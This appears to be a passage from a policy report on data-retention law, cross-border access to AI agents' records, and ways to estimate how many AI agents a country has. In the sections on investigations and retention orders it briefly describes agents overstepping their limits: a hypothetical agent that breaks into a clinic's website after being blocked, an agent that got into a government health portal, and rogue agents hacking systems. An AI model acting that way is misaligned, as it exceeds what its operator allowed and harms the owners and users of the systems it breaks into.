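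These duties apply to companies that carry messages. A model provider receives prompts rather than carrying them, so probably only the GDPR applies to its logs.

The directive also restricts what websites can read from a visitor's device. A site that checks screen size and fonts to tell agents from people may need the visitor's consent. The changes that governments agreed in October would remove the need for consent in more cases, including device security, but it isn't clear that detecting agents would qualify.

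### The Court's rulings on data retention

In 2006 an EU directive required member states to make phone and internet companies keep traffic data. Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework* explains that companies had to store the source, destination, time, duration and type of each communication for six months to two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) because it covered practically everyone, including people with no link to crime.

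Some countries kept similar national laws. In *Tele2* (2016), a case about Swedish and British rules, the Court held that governments could not order general retention of traffic data, even to fight serious crime. They could order targeted retention, such as for particular suspects or places. Police would normally need approval from a court or independent body before looking at the data.

The Court allowed some exceptions in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). A government can order general retention when it faces a serious and genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. The order must have a time limit, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. The Court was more lenient about source addresses, which show where a connection came from but not where it went. Companies could keep everyone's for a limited time to help fight serious crime.

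A second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling, in 2024, concerned a French agency that identifies people who illegally share copyrighted files. The Court accepted general retention of source addresses for ordinary offences too, if companies keep the addresses strictly apart from other data so that nobody can build up a picture of a person's private life.

| Data | When governments can require companies to keep everyone's |
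|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | Only during a serious threat to national security; for serious crime, retention must be targeted |
| Source addresses | For serious crime, or for ordinary crime if companies keep them strictly separate |
| Subscribers' names and contact details | For any crime |

Experts disagree about whether the 2024 ruling marks a change of direction or is specific to its facts, according to Mildebrath and González Vidal's *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (2026). On 3 September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court, proposed extending the ruling's reasoning to all traffic data, provided companies kept each category separate. His opinion isn't binding, and the Court had not yet ruled, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026).

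### An order to keep every connection to an AI service

If a government ordered internet providers to keep a record of every customer's connections to AI model services for a year so that it could count agents, the order would fail. The ePrivacy Directive doesn't allow an exception for that purpose.

If the order was meant to fight crime, the government probably could not defend it as targeted either, even though it covered only a few destinations. It would still cover everyone who used AI, and using AI is not a sign of serious crime.

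National security is the government's best argument. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among recent threats to Europe. A government would have to show a specific, serious threat rather than a general worry about agents, and the order would have to end when the threat did. This limit can be weak in practice. Mildebrath and González Vidal note that French authorities have affirmed a continuous threat since 1994, which critics say has made general retention the rule.

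Keeping only source addresses would be much safer legally. The internet provider would record which customer had which address and when, and a website that an agent attacked would supply the address from its log. Together, these records could identify somebody whose agent ran at home. They wouldn't show which AI service the agent used, and if the agent ran in the cloud, the address would lead to the cloud company instead. Many households may also share one address, so investigators may need port numbers to tell them apart.

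The government might instead order providers to run an agent detector on all their traffic data. The 2020 ruling allows automated analysis of everyone's data only for national security and only for a limited time. The criteria must be reliable and fixed in advance, and a person must check each match. A classifier that keeps learning from new traffic would break the rule on fixed criteria, and one whose alarms were mostly wrong would have trouble meeting the reliability test.

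### Prospects for a new EU retention law

In its 2025 roadmap on police access to data, the European Commission promised to study new data retention rules. It hoped to finish the study by March 2026 and suggested that a proposal could follow by the end of June. But by July, the Commission had not published the results, and at least one influential government had reservations, according to *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026).

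Most governments want companies to keep data for about a year, and want to include more kinds of company, such as providers of VPNs, messaging apps and cloud storage, according to TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* (2025). VPN companies' records could show some of the agent connections that home internet providers can't see.

There is little evidence on how well data retention works. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite a study of 11 countries in which crime began to fall at least a year after retention was introduced, apparently because people felt watched rather than because police caught more criminals. Feeling watched might deter somebody from using an agent for fraud, but it wouldn't prevent an agent from breaking into a website that its operator never told it to attack.

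Germany's government has proposed, without waiting for the EU, that internet providers keep source addresses and some port numbers for three months. The bill was still before parliament in mid-November, when opponents urged members to reject it (Piratenpartei Deutschland, *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht*, 2026). They prefer a "quick freeze", in which companies preserve data only after investigators suspect a crime. A freeze protects most people's privacy, but it can't recover records that a company has already deleted.

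### Britain's internet connection records

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government require much more data retention than the EU Court would normally allow. The Home Secretary can send a company a retention notice, which requires it to keep communications data for up to 12 months. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve the notice. The company generally can't reveal that it has received one, so the public doesn't know which providers keep which data.

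A notice can cover internet connection records, which identify the online service a device connected to and when, but not what was communicated. To see communications data, the police normally need approval from an independent office whose staff are not judges. To read prompts as they travel over the network, investigators would need an interception warrant issued by a minister and approved by a judicial commissioner.

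If the office manager in Leeds ran the agent's software on her own computer, these records could show her firm's connections to a model provider's API, but not that an agent had made them. Like flow records, they would show little about an agent running in the cloud.

In 2024 the UK Parliament added a power better suited to finding unknown operators. It lets intelligence agencies and the National Crime Agency ask which people or devices used a particular service during a particular period. After an attack at 2 a.m., they could ask who was connected to a certain model provider at the time. But if 40,000 customers were connected and 20 of them were running the attacking agents, only one name in 2,000 would be right, and the agencies would need other evidence to narrow the list. The list wouldn't include an attacker who used a VPN or a foreign server.

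The Act doesn't let the government keep connection records just to produce statistics, so Britain couldn't use a retention notice to count agents either.

### One agent, four countries

Suppose a man in Lyon, France, rents a server from an Irish company in Dublin and uses it to run an agent based on an American provider's model. The agent breaks into the website of a clinic in Melbourne, Australia, on 1 March, and the clinic notices on 10 March.

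Each country can easily demand the records held by its own companies. To get the others, investigators have three main tools.

*Mutual legal assistance* is the traditional way to obtain records held abroad. One government asks another to collect the evidence under the second country's law. The legal directory Global Law Experts puts the typical response time at 6 to 18 months, though this is only a rough guide.

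The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. CADE Project's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* reports that it lets authorities in one member state send orders directly to a company's representative in another, and that it covers some cloud services. The company has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. A prosecutor can order subscriber data, but an order for content needs a judge. HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today* reports that a company that ignores an order can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover. Denmark and Britain don't take part.

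The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American companies to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. It also allows agreements that let foreign investigators send orders for evidence of serious crimes directly to those companies. Britain has had such an agreement since 2022 and Australia since 2024, but the EU has none.

The table compares what French and Australian investigators could do. The retention periods are typical rather than guaranteed.

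| Record | French investigators | Australian investigators | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's log, Australia | Mutual legal assistance, 6–18 months | Directly from the clinic, days | Weeks or months |
| Server customer's name, Ireland | e-Evidence order, 10 days | Mutual legal assistance, 6–18 months | Years |
| Prompts, United States | Mutual legal assistance, 6–18 months | Order under the CLOUD Act agreement, perhaps weeks | 30 days on OpenAI's standard API terms |
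| Home internet customer's name, France | French order, days | Mutual legal assistance, 6–18 months | At least a year |

The Australians can get the prompts quickly, but only if they know which model provider to ask. Their best clue is an address in Dublin. If they formally asked Ireland for help on 10 March, they might not get an answer until September, more than five months after the provider deleted the prompts.

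French authorities could move faster if they already suspected the man in Lyon. If they sent the Irish company an order on 10 March, the company would have to answer by 20 March. With a judge's approval, the order could cover the server's files, which might name the model provider. The authorities would then have 11 days to get the prompts preserved before the 30-day period ended.

Informal cooperation could save time. The server is in Ireland, so Irish police could open their own investigation, get the customer's name and alert France. If the server company were American, the Australians might also be able to get the name directly from the company under their CLOUD Act agreement.

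### Conflicting laws and missing records

American law generally prevents a US company from giving the content of communications directly to a foreign government, unless an agreement like Australia's applies. French authorities could send an e-Evidence order to the model provider's representative in the EU, but the provider might then have to break either European or American law. ComplexDiscovery's *Seven Days Out* notes that no agreement between the EU and the United States resolves this conflict. The provider might also argue that the regulation doesn't apply to it, because it covers data-processing services only if storage is a defining part of what they offer, a description that fits a rented server better than a model's API.

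It would probably be easier to have the prompts preserved than to obtain them. If the regulation does cover the provider, a preservation order would make it keep them for 60 days, which the French could extend by 30, according to the law firm Reed Smith. If the French sent their request for the prompts within that time, the provider would have to keep the prompts until it produced them.

None of this helps if the provider never stored the prompts. Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package* notes that the regulation doesn't require companies to keep data in advance. The law firm Schoenherr explains that it also doesn't allow investigators to monitor future communications. If the man in Lyon had a no-retention contract, the files on his server might be the only record of what he told the agent to do.

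The ten-day limit is also a legal deadline, not a measured response time. Many member states had not finished the national laws they needed when the regulation took effect, according to Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force*.

These tools are mainly for criminal investigations, which may be a problem when an agent causes harm that nobody intended. Suppose the man in Lyon had only asked for the clinic's opening hours, and the agent broke in after the site blocked it. Hacking laws usually require intent, so he may not have committed a crime. Police could investigate until they ruled out a crime, but a regulator that wanted to prevent a repeat couldn't use an e-Evidence order to get the agent's records. The regulator might have to depend on the model provider to report the incident, as Australia did when OpenAI's own agent got into a government health portal.

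## Estimating a national number of agents

An official who wants a national figure for the number of agents has to rely on companies' totals, surveys and public data, because warrants and e-Evidence orders don't help with counting them. The official also has to choose what to count, and that choice alone can change the answer several hundredfold.

### One firm, six totals

Suppose an insurance broker in Bristol has 40 staff and two accounts, one with an agent service and one with a model provider. It has set up three deployments, meaning agents with their own purpose, instructions and tools:

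- The claims agent starts a new instance for each of 240 claims a day, and each instance runs for six minutes.
- The quotes agent starts a new instance for each of 40 customers a day, and each runs for 12 minutes.
- The bookkeeping agent has one instance, which runs for the whole eight-hour working day.

The average number of instances running during the day's 480 minutes is:

running at once = instances started × minutes each one runs / 480

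This gives three claims instances (240 × 6 / 480), one quotes instance and one bookkeeping instance, or five in all. If an update made each quotes instance start ten sub-agents, one for each insurer, and each sub-agent ran for six minutes, there would be 400 more starts a day and, on average, five more instances running.

| Unit | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 2 | 2 |
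| Deployments | 3 | 3 |
| Instances running at once, on average | 5 | 10 |
| Instances started in a day | 281 | 681 |

The broker handles no more customers than before. If a popular product changed its design in this way, a national count of instances could double without any more work getting done. The count also depends on the time of day, since the broker has no agents running at three in the morning.

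Deployments are probably the best unit for most statistics, because a firm can usually list them and an economist can classify them by purpose. A statistical office would still need rules for counting them, such as whether the broker has one deployment or 40 if it gives all 40 staff the same assistant. The number of instances running at once is more useful to officials who plan electricity supply or respond to an emergency.

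### Which country an agent belongs to

The broker's quotes agent might run on a server in Dublin and collect prices from a German insurer's website. Ireland could count the agent because it is hosted there, Britain because it is run for a British firm, and Germany because it acts on a German site. Adding the three countries' figures together would then count it three times.

Each rule suits a different purpose. A government that wants to know how many agents it could order companies to switch off needs the number hosted in the country, and local hardware sets only a loose upper limit on that number. For statistics on jobs and productivity, it needs the number run for residents. Officials responsible for security or consumer protection may care more about agents that act on the country's websites, wherever those agents are hosted. Economic statisticians already make a similar distinction between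 gross domestic product, which covers what is produced in a country, and gross national income, which covers what its residents earn.

Business surveys are best suited to estimating the residents' figure. Website measurements are suited to the third figure, but they mostly count requests. The proposed US register would list companies rather than agents.

### Users that providers report

A provider can count its own customers more accurately than any outsider, but the count depends on how it defines a user. Matias and Zhang cite a report from early October that Meta's Muse had more than four million users. According to Meta's own October figures, more than 10 million people had set it up and roughly 2.5 million used it daily. All three figures could be correct, because they may refer to different dates or definitions of a user.

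For a personal agent, the number of users is close to the number of deployments. The user count includes people who tried the agent once and gave up, unless the provider excludes them. Adding up several providers' totals would also count each person once for every provider they use.

Business accounts cause the opposite error, an undercount. The Bristol broker would appear as one customer of its model provider, and so would an agent company with a million users. Agents that run open-weight models on their operators' own machines wouldn't appear at all.

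A government could improve these figures by setting one definition of what to count, such as accounts that ran an agent in the past 30 days, sorted by the customer's country. Providers would also need to agree on what to record. Srikumar and Nguyen call for a shared format for recording the model an agent called, the tools it used and the data it accessed. Providers could estimate the number of sub-agents by examining one session in every 1,000, much as network companies sample packets.

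### What official surveys count

The US Census Bureau runs the most frequent official survey of AI use. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), the sample contains about 1.2 million firms in six panels, and the Bureau questions each panel once every 12 weeks for a year. The sample excludes farms and businesses without employees. In the questionnaire (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey*, 2025), the Bureau asks whether the firm used AI in the past two weeks and gives "virtual agents" as one of several examples. Firms can answer only yes, no or don't know.

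The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of firms surveyed between December and May said they used AI. The share reached 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the later surveys. That would be about 1.5 million of the roughly six million U.S. firms with employees. Each firm counts once, though some may run thousands of agents and others only use software that forecasts sales.

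About 117,000 firms, or 10% of those asked, responded while the bureau's survey included extra questions on AI. With that many responses, random error is small. The greater risk is bias, because firms that use AI may be more likely to respond. If they were twice as likely, a true rate of AI use of 14% would appear as 25%, unless the bureau's weighting corrected for this.

The U.S. Census Bureau has changed the wording of its survey question on AI use twice in a year. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) compares the answers of firms with at least 250 employees. In September 2025, about 12% said they used AI in "producing goods or services". The bureau then began asking about "any of its business functions", and by February 2026 about 30% said yes. Most of that rise probably came from the new wording. In October 2026, after a presidential order, the bureau replaced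 "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The national rate was 24.6% in the last survey before this change and 24.2% in the next, so the new term seems to have had little effect.

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI. Its fortnightly survey is voluntary, and 38,637 businesses, or 26.7%, responded. The survey excludes several industries, including public health care, public education, and finance and insurance, so it would miss the Bristol broker. Only 10% of the businesses that used AI said they used it extensively, and large businesses were much more likely than small ones to be unsure. The ONS plans to measure "agentic workflows" in future.

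In the European Union, 20.0% of businesses used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1310* (2025) sets out the questions for 2026. It lists eight kinds of AI technology, such as speech recognition and image generation, but not agents. The closest category is AI that automates workflows or helps with decisions, which would also cover much simpler software. The Commission's *Rozporządzenie wykonawcze Komisji (UE) 2026/1566* (2026), which sets the rules for 2027, doesn't list agents either. It requires data only on businesses with at least ten people and leaves out finance.

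Surveys of workers give much higher figures than surveys of firms. In the United States, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, when about 18% of firms reported using AI, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). In Britain, 55% of employees told the ONS that they used AI for work or education. The figures differ partly because large firms, which use AI more, employ a large share of workers, and partly because some staff use AI without telling their managers. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* interviewed the person responsible for technology at each of 3,500 businesses, and acknowledges that this method can't detect such "shadow" use.

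Survey results can also depend on who in the firm answers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. Its figure for British firms was 71%, about twice the ONS's. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* uses companies' spending to estimate the US rate at 46.6%. But Ramp, which provides company payment cards, has data only on its own customers, and spending records miss free tools.

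The ITU's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025) notes that it is hard for firms to answer even a simple question about AI, because many ordinary programs now contain it or are marketed as containing it. A question about agents could be harder still, because software companies use the word loosely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* suggests that the Census Bureau ask firms how much they spend on AI agents. Spending would at least separate heavy users from light ones, though falling prices could hide a rise in use.

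### Scanning the internet for OpenClaw

Agents that people install themselves rarely appear in providers' totals or business surveys, but internet scans can find some of them. For example, OpenClaw, an agent that became popular in early 2026, runs on the user's computer or rented server and has a control page that opens in a browser. If the user leaves that page open to the internet, a scanner that tries large numbers of addresses can find it.

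Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) reports 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January, found by searching for the titles of their control pages. SecurityScorecard, another security company, first found 24,034 with a similar search, and more than 40,000 by the time it finished its report, according to Techzine. Its count had passed 135,000 by 12 February, according to Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026). Censys confirmed 63,070 installations on 31 March.

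According to longform.social, the two companies measured different things at different times. Their figures therefore don't show that more than half of the installations disappeared between February and March. Users may also have made their installations safer. An installation drops out of the count when its user closes the control page to outsiders, even if the agent keeps running.

Censys and SecurityScorecard disagree about whether a new OpenClaw installation is open to the internet by default. Censys says it accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, in which case scans mainly find installations whose users changed that setting. SecurityScorecard says it is open, according to Techzine. The default may have differed between versions. Even if SecurityScorecard is right, most home routers block incoming connections, so a scan would miss many agents on home computers.

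Scans can also overcount. A rented server may be counted twice if its address changes during a scan lasting several days, and some installations may be abandoned or decoys. One installation might run a dozen agents or none, so a scan doesn't count instances in the sense used for the Bristol broker.

Scans show where a server is, which may not be where its user lives. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the exposed installations were concentrated at large cloud and hosting companies. A country with many data centres would therefore seem to have many OpenClaw users, even if most of the people using those servers lived elsewhere.

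### What 177,000 tools reveal

Another approach is to count the tools that agents use. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, searched GitHub and a registry called Smithery for servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. An AI model removed entries that weren't real servers or didn't clearly describe their tools. Of 73,338 candidates, 19,388 remained, offering 177,436 tools in total.

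The number of tools is a poor guide to the number of agents, because one agent may have 50 tools and a million agents may share a single tool. The two are easy to confuse. For example, Matias and Zhang's summary of Stein's study refers to half of "downloaded agents" being able to operate in unconstrained environments, but Stein measured downloads of tools.

Stein estimated use from downloads, which were available for only 3,854 of the servers. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Downloads count installations, not how often agents use a tool afterwards, so a developer who sets up a new virtual machine every morning may add 20 downloads a month, while someone who installs the tool once and uses it all year adds one. The figures also exclude tools that run on another company's server, private copies and the ready-made connections in products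 such as Claude.

Developers are probably overrepresented in the download data. Software and IT tools made up 90% of downloads but 80% of the uses that Smithery recorded, which include uses of remotely hosted tools.

The study also uses downloaders' internet addresses to estimate where tools are used. This data covers only 528 servers and comes from one registry, whose users are mostly Western. The paper gives the US share as about 50% in its results and 57% in its conclusion. An office in a smaller country that accounts for perhaps 2% of downloads couldn't infer much about that country's agents from this data.

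Tool data is better for spotting new kinds of use. Tools that change something, such as a file or a web page, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months. The number of servers with payment tools grew from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026. Growth like this could prompt a financial regulator to investigate before any survey had a question about payment tools. But Stein expects the method to stop working if agents start writing their own tools as they need them.

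### Estimating the total from two lists

All these sources are incomplete, but comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes show how much is missing. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations, and census offices use a version to estimate how many people they missed.

Suppose, hypothetically, that model providers know of 40,000 deployments in a country. Websites have seen 10,000, of which 2,000 are also on the providers' list. The providers therefore know of a fifth of the deployments that websites have seen. If they know of a fifth of all deployments too, the total is five times their list:

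N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40,000 × 10,000 / 2,000 = 200,000

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of deployments on both. Together the lists contain 48,000 different deployments, so the method estimates that another 152,000 are on neither.

Both lists have to use the same unit, country rule and period. The office must also recognise when two entries are the same deployment, which requires an identifier that both lists record. Names that agents choose for themselves, like those on the German wiki, wouldn't be good enough. If the office missed 500 of the 2,000 matches, its estimate would rise to about 267,000.

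The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a deployment more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful for agents. An operator who openly identifies an agent to websites is probably also more likely to use an ordinary account with a large provider. Suppose there really are 200,000 deployments, and 40,000 of them identify themselves:

| | Open about being agents | Not open | Total |
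|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 40,000 | 160,000 | 200,000 |
| Known to providers | 24,000 | 16,000 | 40,000 |
| Seen by websites | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| On both lists | 4,800 | 200 | 5,000 |

The lists are as long as before, but they now share 5,000 deployments. The formula gives 40,000 × 10,000 / 5,000, or 80,000, which is less than half the true number. Applying it to each group separately would give the right answers, 40,000 and 160,000. But the office would have to know which group each deployment belonged to, and other shared traits that it hadn't thought of might also skew the estimate. A third list, such as one from payment companies, could help it check for these.

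A large sample doesn't solve this problem. In the original example, random error alone would give a 95% range of about 192,000 to 208,000. An office that published only that range would make the estimate look far more reliable than it is.

The formula leaves out agents that can't appear on either list. If 50,000 agents used local models to sort files on office computers and never visited a website, the true total would be 250,000, but the formula would still give 200,000. It would also miss malicious agents whose operators use local models and avoid websites that keep track of agents.

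### Totals that don't expose customers

Providers may refuse to publish even totals if a competitor could use them to learn about a customer. For example, a small change in a total could reveal that a bank had just started using agents. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding a random number to each total before publication. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census.

The strength of the protection depends on a privacy parameter, usually written ε (epsilon). A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. At ε = 0.1, including a particular customer's data can make any published result at most about 11% more likely. The usual method draws the noise from a distribution with this scale:

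noise scale = largest change one customer can make / ε

If each customer runs at most one agent, the noise scale is 1 / 0.1 = 10. The noise falls within 30 of zero about 95% of the time, which hardly matters for a total of 40,000. If one customer may run 1,000 agents, the scale is 1,000 / 0.1 = 10,000, and the 95% range widens to 30,000 in either direction. A true total of 40,000 might then appear as 10,000 or 70,000.

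A provider could therefore report personal and business agents separately. For business agents, it could count at most 50 per customer, which would cut the noise scale to 500, but the total would miss most of the agents run by the largest customers. It might be better to report how many customers run 1–9 agents, 10–99, 100–999 and so on. Each customer is in only one band, so noise with a scale of 10 would be enough for every band.

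Repeated reports weaken the protection, because anyone can average out the noise over a long series. Twelve monthly reports at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of up to 1.2, which means one customer's data could make a set of results more than three times as likely. Quarterly reports would be safer and still frequent enough for most policy.

Finding the overlap between two lists requires matching individual deployments, which can't be done with noisy totals. A statistical office could match them using coded identifiers and publish only the result. Many offices already have the legal protections for this. The US Census Bureau, for example, must keep the answers to its business survey confidential and use them only for statistics.

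### What a statistical office could publish now

No office yet has the two lists, and the available figures don't add up to a national number of agents. An office could still publish the figures by category if it stated what each one covers.

| Category | Latest figures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI | 25.0%, to 1 November 2026 | Firms with employees, except farms; any AI, not just agents |
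| UK firms that use AI | About 35%, June 2026 | Ten or more employees; several industries missing; any AI |
| People with a Muse agent | More than 10 million, of whom about 2.5 million use it daily, October 2026 | United States and Canada; one product |
| Exposed OpenClaw installations | Between 21,639 and more than 135,000, January to March 2026 | Worldwide; only those that scanners can reach |
| Downloads of agent tools | 14 million a month, February 2026 | Worldwide; about a fifth of the public servers in Stein's study |

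If an office knows roughly how much a source misses, it could turn the source's count into a range. Suppose a small survey of OpenClaw users suggested that scans find between 5% and 50% of installations. Censys found 63,070 in March, so the worldwide total would be between about 126,000 and 1.26 million. That range is wide, but readers could see which assumption produced it, and a better survey would narrow it.

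Trends are more reliable than levels if a source keeps the same method and misses a similar share each time. Trends can still differ enormously between measures. The share of US firms using AI grew about 1.4-fold between November 2025 and early October 2026, while monthly downloads of agent tools grew 175-fold in the 13 months to February. It would be badly misleading to report that agent use had risen 175-fold. When an office has to reword a survey question, it could keep the old wording for half its sample for a few months, so that readers could separate the effect of the wording from real change.

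The cheapest improvement would be to add two questions to an existing business survey: whether the firm has any software that uses AI to carry out a series of actions by itself, and how many such agents it has set up, in bands such as 1, 2–9, 10–99 and 100 or more. Large firms might struggle to answer, as they already do with the ONS's questions on how extensively they use AI, so the survey would need a "don't know" option. The ONS plans to choose by March 2027 its priorities for measuring AI, and could test such questions then. The EU has already set the questions for its 2027 survey, so it is unlikely to cover agents before 2028.
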